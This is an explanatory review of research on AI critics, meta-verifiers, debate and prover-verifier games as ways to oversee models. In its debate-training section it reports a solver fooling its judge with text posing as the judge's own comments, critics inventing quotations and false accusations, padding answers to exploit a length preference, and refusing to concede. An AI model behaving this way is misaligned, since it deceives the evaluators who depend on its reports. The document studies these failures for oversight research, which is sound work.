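There is little evidence for the expected division, in which AI reviewers are good at catching technical errors and bad at judging significance. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which AI reviews contained factual errors and assessed scientific validity and technical depth only superficially, so some systems evidently struggled with technical assessment too. Russo and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Review Lottery* that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. Generous scores are a problem, but they don't reveal which flaws the reviews left out.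 The method that Kim, Yoon and colleagues used on criticisms of papers from Nature journals would be more informative, because it grades significance separately from correctness.

Thakkar and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised study of about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, in which an AI criticised the human reviews rather than the papers. According to Wang and colleagues, the system looked for problems such as vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Such feedback can make a criticism more legible, which helps authors if the criticism is sound. It is much less useful to a reviewer who has written a clear, polite and accurate review of minor flaws but missed the main one.

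Review scores are also a poor guide to what people will act on. Padded reviews got higher scores in Goldberg and colleagues' trial, but developers in Cynthia and colleagues' study were less likely to resolve long comments. The two studies differ in many ways, and long code comments may describe harder problems. But unlike a developer, a person who scores a review doesn't have to do the work it asks for.

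### Covering everything or choosing what matters

Photography critiques are even harder to check against a correct answer than peer reviews. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques from nine AI models with the three highest-voted human critiques for each of 1,227 photographs from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers ask for advice.

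People were more selective than the models, mentioning composition in 48% of critiques and lighting in 23%. Every model mentioned composition at least 97% of the time and lighting between 62% and 93% of the time, without being given a list of aspects to cover. The models' critiques averaged 101 to 151 words, compared with 54 for people, but length only partly explains why they mentioned these aspects more often. When the researchers asked seven of the models for 30 to 60 words, composition still appeared in at least 91% of critiques.

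The true gaps are probably smaller, because the researchers' keyword search missed more in the informal human comments. People on a forum can also read earlier replies and skip points others have made. The models became somewhat more selective when they had to write three critiques of a photograph at once.

Four AI judges chose the critique they thought would be more useful to the photographer. On average, they preferred GPT-5.5's critiques to the human critic's 94% of the time, or 86% with the tighter word limit. For two small models, the rate ranged from 9% to 81% depending on the judge. Human annotators rated only how similar the critiques were, so photographers might have chosen differently.

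This habit of covering every aspect is nearly the opposite of legibility bias in the strict sense, since it makes a critic less likely to omit the important one. The problem is closer to padding, because the photographer has to work out which remark matters. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not identify the most serious flaw in each photograph, so their results can't show whether the models gave it enough weight.

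A long list of points in a critique may also affect the reader's verdict. Wang and colleagues asked four people to score a paper that ICLR had rejected, using a detailed critique by ChatGPT 5.1. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of ten, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The researchers suggest that the many strengths and weaknesses listed in the critique may have drawn the scores towards the middle. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one paper and four people. Two of the four never consulted the paper, so their scores may have been close because they had the same information.

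All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, but one thought it made the result worse and worried that the critique was biased. ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 based on its own critique. The people and the model had the same list of strengths and weaknesses but weighted them differently.

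## Training schemes that check the critique's claims

A hurried rater and a developer who dismisses a warning can make the same mistake, since neither has to check whether the flaw is real. Some training schemes add a step meant to check this. A second model can review the critique, an opponent can argue against it, or training can reward explanations that a weaker model can verify. Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on mathematics, code and other problems with known answers.

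### A second model reviews the critique

DeepSeekMath-V2, a system for writing mathematical proofs, includes a critic that summarises a proof's flaws and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first rewarded the critic for matching a mathematician's score:

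reward = format × (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|)

Format is 1 if the response contains both a summary and a score, and 0 if it doesn't.

Under this reward, a critic that correctly gives a bad proof a score of 0 gets the full reward even if the error it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, which they call a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They multiply the original reward by the meta-verifier's quality rating, which ranges from 0 to 1.

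The meta-verifier's average quality rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on validation proofs, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But training had rewarded the critic for getting high ratings from the meta-verifier, so the improvement may be partly superficial.

The effect on hard flaws depends on what the meta-verifier can confirm. Suppose a proof contains an obvious slip and a fatal error that is difficult to follow, and an expert has scored it 0. If the meta-verifier gives 1 to confirmed flaws that justify the score and 0 to everything else, the rewards are:

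| What the critic reports | Its score for the proof | Reward without the meta-verifier | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the slip, treated as fatal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An invented fatal error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The real fatal error | 0 | 1 | The chance that the meta-verifier confirms it |

The extra check removes the reward for inventing flaws. It also makes reporting the slip more rewarding than reporting the fatal error whenever the meta-verifier would confirm the fatal error less than half the time. Without the check, reporting the fatal error always earned twice as much. As with human raters, guarding against invented flaws can favour flaws that are easy to confirm, although a capable model should confirm many that a person with ten minutes can't.

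The same problem can affect the labels. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians' scores with automatic ones. They ran the critic many times on each proof and had several meta-verifier assessments vote on each critique that reported flaws. They labelled the proof correct if the votes confirmed none of the reported flaws. In quality checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but majority votes tend to miss flaws that are hard to confirm. If each assessment has an independent 30% chance of recognising a real flaw, a majority of five will recognise it only 16% of the time. A critic that reported the flaw could then lose reward for contradicting the label.

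In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the second model an expert analysis of each proof. Mathematicians separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation. They read each proof to the end because proofs written by models often contain a trivial error before a serious one. The second model compared each critique with the expert's analysis and rewarded it for the right verdict, the errors it covered and the quality of its reasons.

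A critic trained this way rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for a critic rewarded only for the right verdict and 51.6% before training. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the critic whose reasons were checked caught at most four or five more invalid proofs than the verdict-only critic.

When critiques are graded against an answer key, an important flaw can earn full credit even if it is hard to confirm from scratch. Planted bugs have the same advantage, but Kong and colleagues used errors that models had made on their own. The drawback is that experts have to find the flaws first. The study used about 2,000 expert annotations, and a critic could lose reward for finding a flaw the expert had missed.

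They also ran their final critic eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. This helps catch flaws that are hard to detect, because only one run has to detect them. If each run independently had a 30% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one of the eight would detect it 94% of the time. In the experiment, the rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

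GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in the full benchmark, but only 55.1% when counting just the rejections whose reasons matched the expert's. When it rejected a valid proof, it had nearly always mistaken a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation for a serious error.

*Judging the Justification* (2026) scores explanations for soundness and for coverage, which is whether they include the decisive error. In one example, a model twice preferred the right answer to a travel problem, 6.62 hours, over a wrong one of about five minutes. In one explanation it identified the faulty unit conversion, but in the other it called the five-minute figure correct and justified its choice mostly by the right answer's presentation. A coverage score can therefore penalise legibility bias directly.

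The form of the evidence can also restrict which flaws a critic reports. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies second-level checking to images. It got better results when the critic marked faults with boxes than when it described them in words, although the setup with boxes also applied the rewards differently. Like CriticGPT's quotations, boxes suit only flaws with a definite location.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

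In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. A critic whose comments nobody contests is in much the same position as a consultant. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors people made in earlier consultancy experiments happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

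In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and it helped more when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive. But the debaters could quote from the stories, so some of the benefit probably came from the judge seeing parts of the text.

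*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code. Debate beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The researchers considered consultancy a weak comparison because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

A more recent experiment with people found a clearer benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not change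 significantly among people who questioned a single consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, so about half of the debate group's gain only offset the beliefs that had misled people.

AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debate in one setting. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

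In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy comparison, the first model defended its own solution without a critic. Neither the first model nor the critic was assigned a position to defend.

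Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two. The score weights right and wrong solutions equally, and the largest improvement was on wrong ones. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the other two pairs. One of those judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one.

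Further replies added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first comment. This is disappointing if an opponent is meant to expose weak criticism. But nobody had trained these critics to win, and on the logic puzzles in particular they erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, so replies had few invented flaws to expose.

### Training critics to win debates

Debate can also provide the reward during training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early experiment in which judges became four percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained to win. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

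Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model as both a solver of competition mathematics problems and a critic that argues against the solution. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged eight times whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

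Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Rewarding correct answers directly gave a peak of 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and the peak with direct rewards.

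In this game, the judge rules on whether the final answer is right, so a trivial complaint should earn little even if the judge can easily confirm it. If a judge had to decide whether the withdrawal function was safe to use, the naming comment would win almost no votes. The timing comment would win some, and its main competitor would be an invented flaw.

The trained critics partly followed this pattern. With the ordinary judge, the critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which convinced the judge. It also raised quibbles about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real, but these rarely won a majority of votes.

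When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Almost all of its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes.

This resembles the approval model's prediction that weaker judges push critics towards flaws that are easier to check, but the evidence is only suggestive. It comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, the judge was a model, and the researchers did not count the deeper errors that the critic left out. A copying mistake can also be the reason an answer is wrong.

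Letting the solver reply helped when the judge was weak. The judge focused more on the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no reply. The replies were not especially thoughtful, and relied partly on capital letters and accusations against the critic.

The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its comments got much longer and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the same experiment, that the judge might miss subtle flaws as a result. They care mainly about the solver, since their method discards the critic after training. A developer who wanted to keep the critic would have more reason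 to worry, because late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when instructed to.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict. Training progressed slowly, although the critic learned to classify solutions accurately when it gave the verdict itself. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or voted too inconsistently. This seriously limits the method for hard flaws, because a critic may correctly classify a solution as wrong and still receive little reward for reporting it.

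### Training for checkability

A prover-verifier game rewards a model for writing solutions that a much weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used grade-school mathematics problems and repeated these steps for several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
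2. A large model, the prover, plays two roles. The "helpful" prover tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover tries to write incorrect ones that do.
3. Solutions from both roles go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how far the verifier's score exceeded the average for similar attempts. A helpful prover gained that amount for a correct solution and lost it for an incorrect one, while these rewards were reversed for the sneaky prover. Solutions that scored at or below the average earned −1 in either role.

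To test whether people found the solutions easier to check, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. People became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. The model solved each problem in several ways within one response, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

As checkability training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned partly from human-written mathematics, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though that result comes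 from a pilot study with design flaws.

Training worked when the weaker model, the verifier, had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers that were hard to follow.

The experiment trained a prover to write solutions to the problems it was given. A critic has more freedom because it can make its work easier to check by choosing a different flaw to report. A reward for checkability might teach it to explain the timing error better. If that raised the chance of confirmation from 15% to 40%, the timing comment would earn 4.0 in the approval model, about twice as much as the naming comment. Otherwise, the critic would still do better to make the naming comment.

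In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem, and another learns to translate the finished solution into a form that a verifier can check. The solutions became easier to follow, according to a qualitative assessment, and lost no accuracy. The researchers left a study with people to future work.

The same separation could be more valuable for critics. One model could select flaws by importance and another could learn to explain them, so the reward for clarity would not affect which flaws are selected. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

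### A flaw that takes an expert an hour to confirm

Suppose the withdrawal function belongs to a large program that does lock each account, but the lock expires after 30 seconds. If the database stalls longer than that, a second withdrawal can read the old balance before the first has written the new one. To confirm this, an expert needs to spend an hour reading several files and checking how long the database can stall.

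A meta-verifier might take only minutes to check a flaw that takes a person an hour of reading, since that reading isn't necessarily hard for a model. If it could confirm the flaw reliably, training would encourage the critic to report it. Otherwise, an answer key would solve the problem for training, but an expert would have to spend an hour on each annotation, so 2,000 annotations would take roughly one person's working year.

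Debate could shorten the hour of checking by narrowing the disagreement. The opponent might accept that the lock expires but deny that the database ever stalls for 30 seconds, so the judge would need to check only the database's records. This works only if the judge checks and the dispute can be reduced to something checkable, which obfuscated arguments prevent. Kenton and colleagues' format, with at most 150 words for the critic and one reply, would leave little room for such an exchange.

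Checkability training would improve the explanation. The critic might write that the first withdrawal locks the account at 0 seconds, the lock expires at 30, the second withdrawal reads the balance at 31, and the first withdrawal writes its result at 35. Most programmers could follow that quickly, but somebody would still have to confirm the lock's time limit and the first withdrawal's stall. If the verifier couldn't confirm them, the critic would get a higher reward for reporting something else.

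Marro and colleagues also let a critic make a smaller claim than that an answer is wrong. An "obscurity claim" says that nobody can verify the answer within the budget because it leaves out an important step. For example, the critic could object that the program gives no reason to think the lock will outlast the write. A verifier might uphold that objection in a few minutes, and the developer, who knows the system, could investigate whether it will. But the same objection would apply to many sound programs, so a critic that used it freely would produce a lot of nitpicks.

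All three schemes should work better against an invented version of this flaw. Suppose the claim depends on six facts, and a checker independently judges each one correctly 90% of the time. The checker accepts the claim only if all six seem true. If one is false, it will reject the claim at least 90% of the time, but if all six are true, it will accept the claim only 53% of the time. That is barely above the 50% at which reporting the fatal error in the proof began to bring the critic more reward than reporting the slip. With ten facts, acceptance falls to 35%, and the critic would earn more by reporting the slip.
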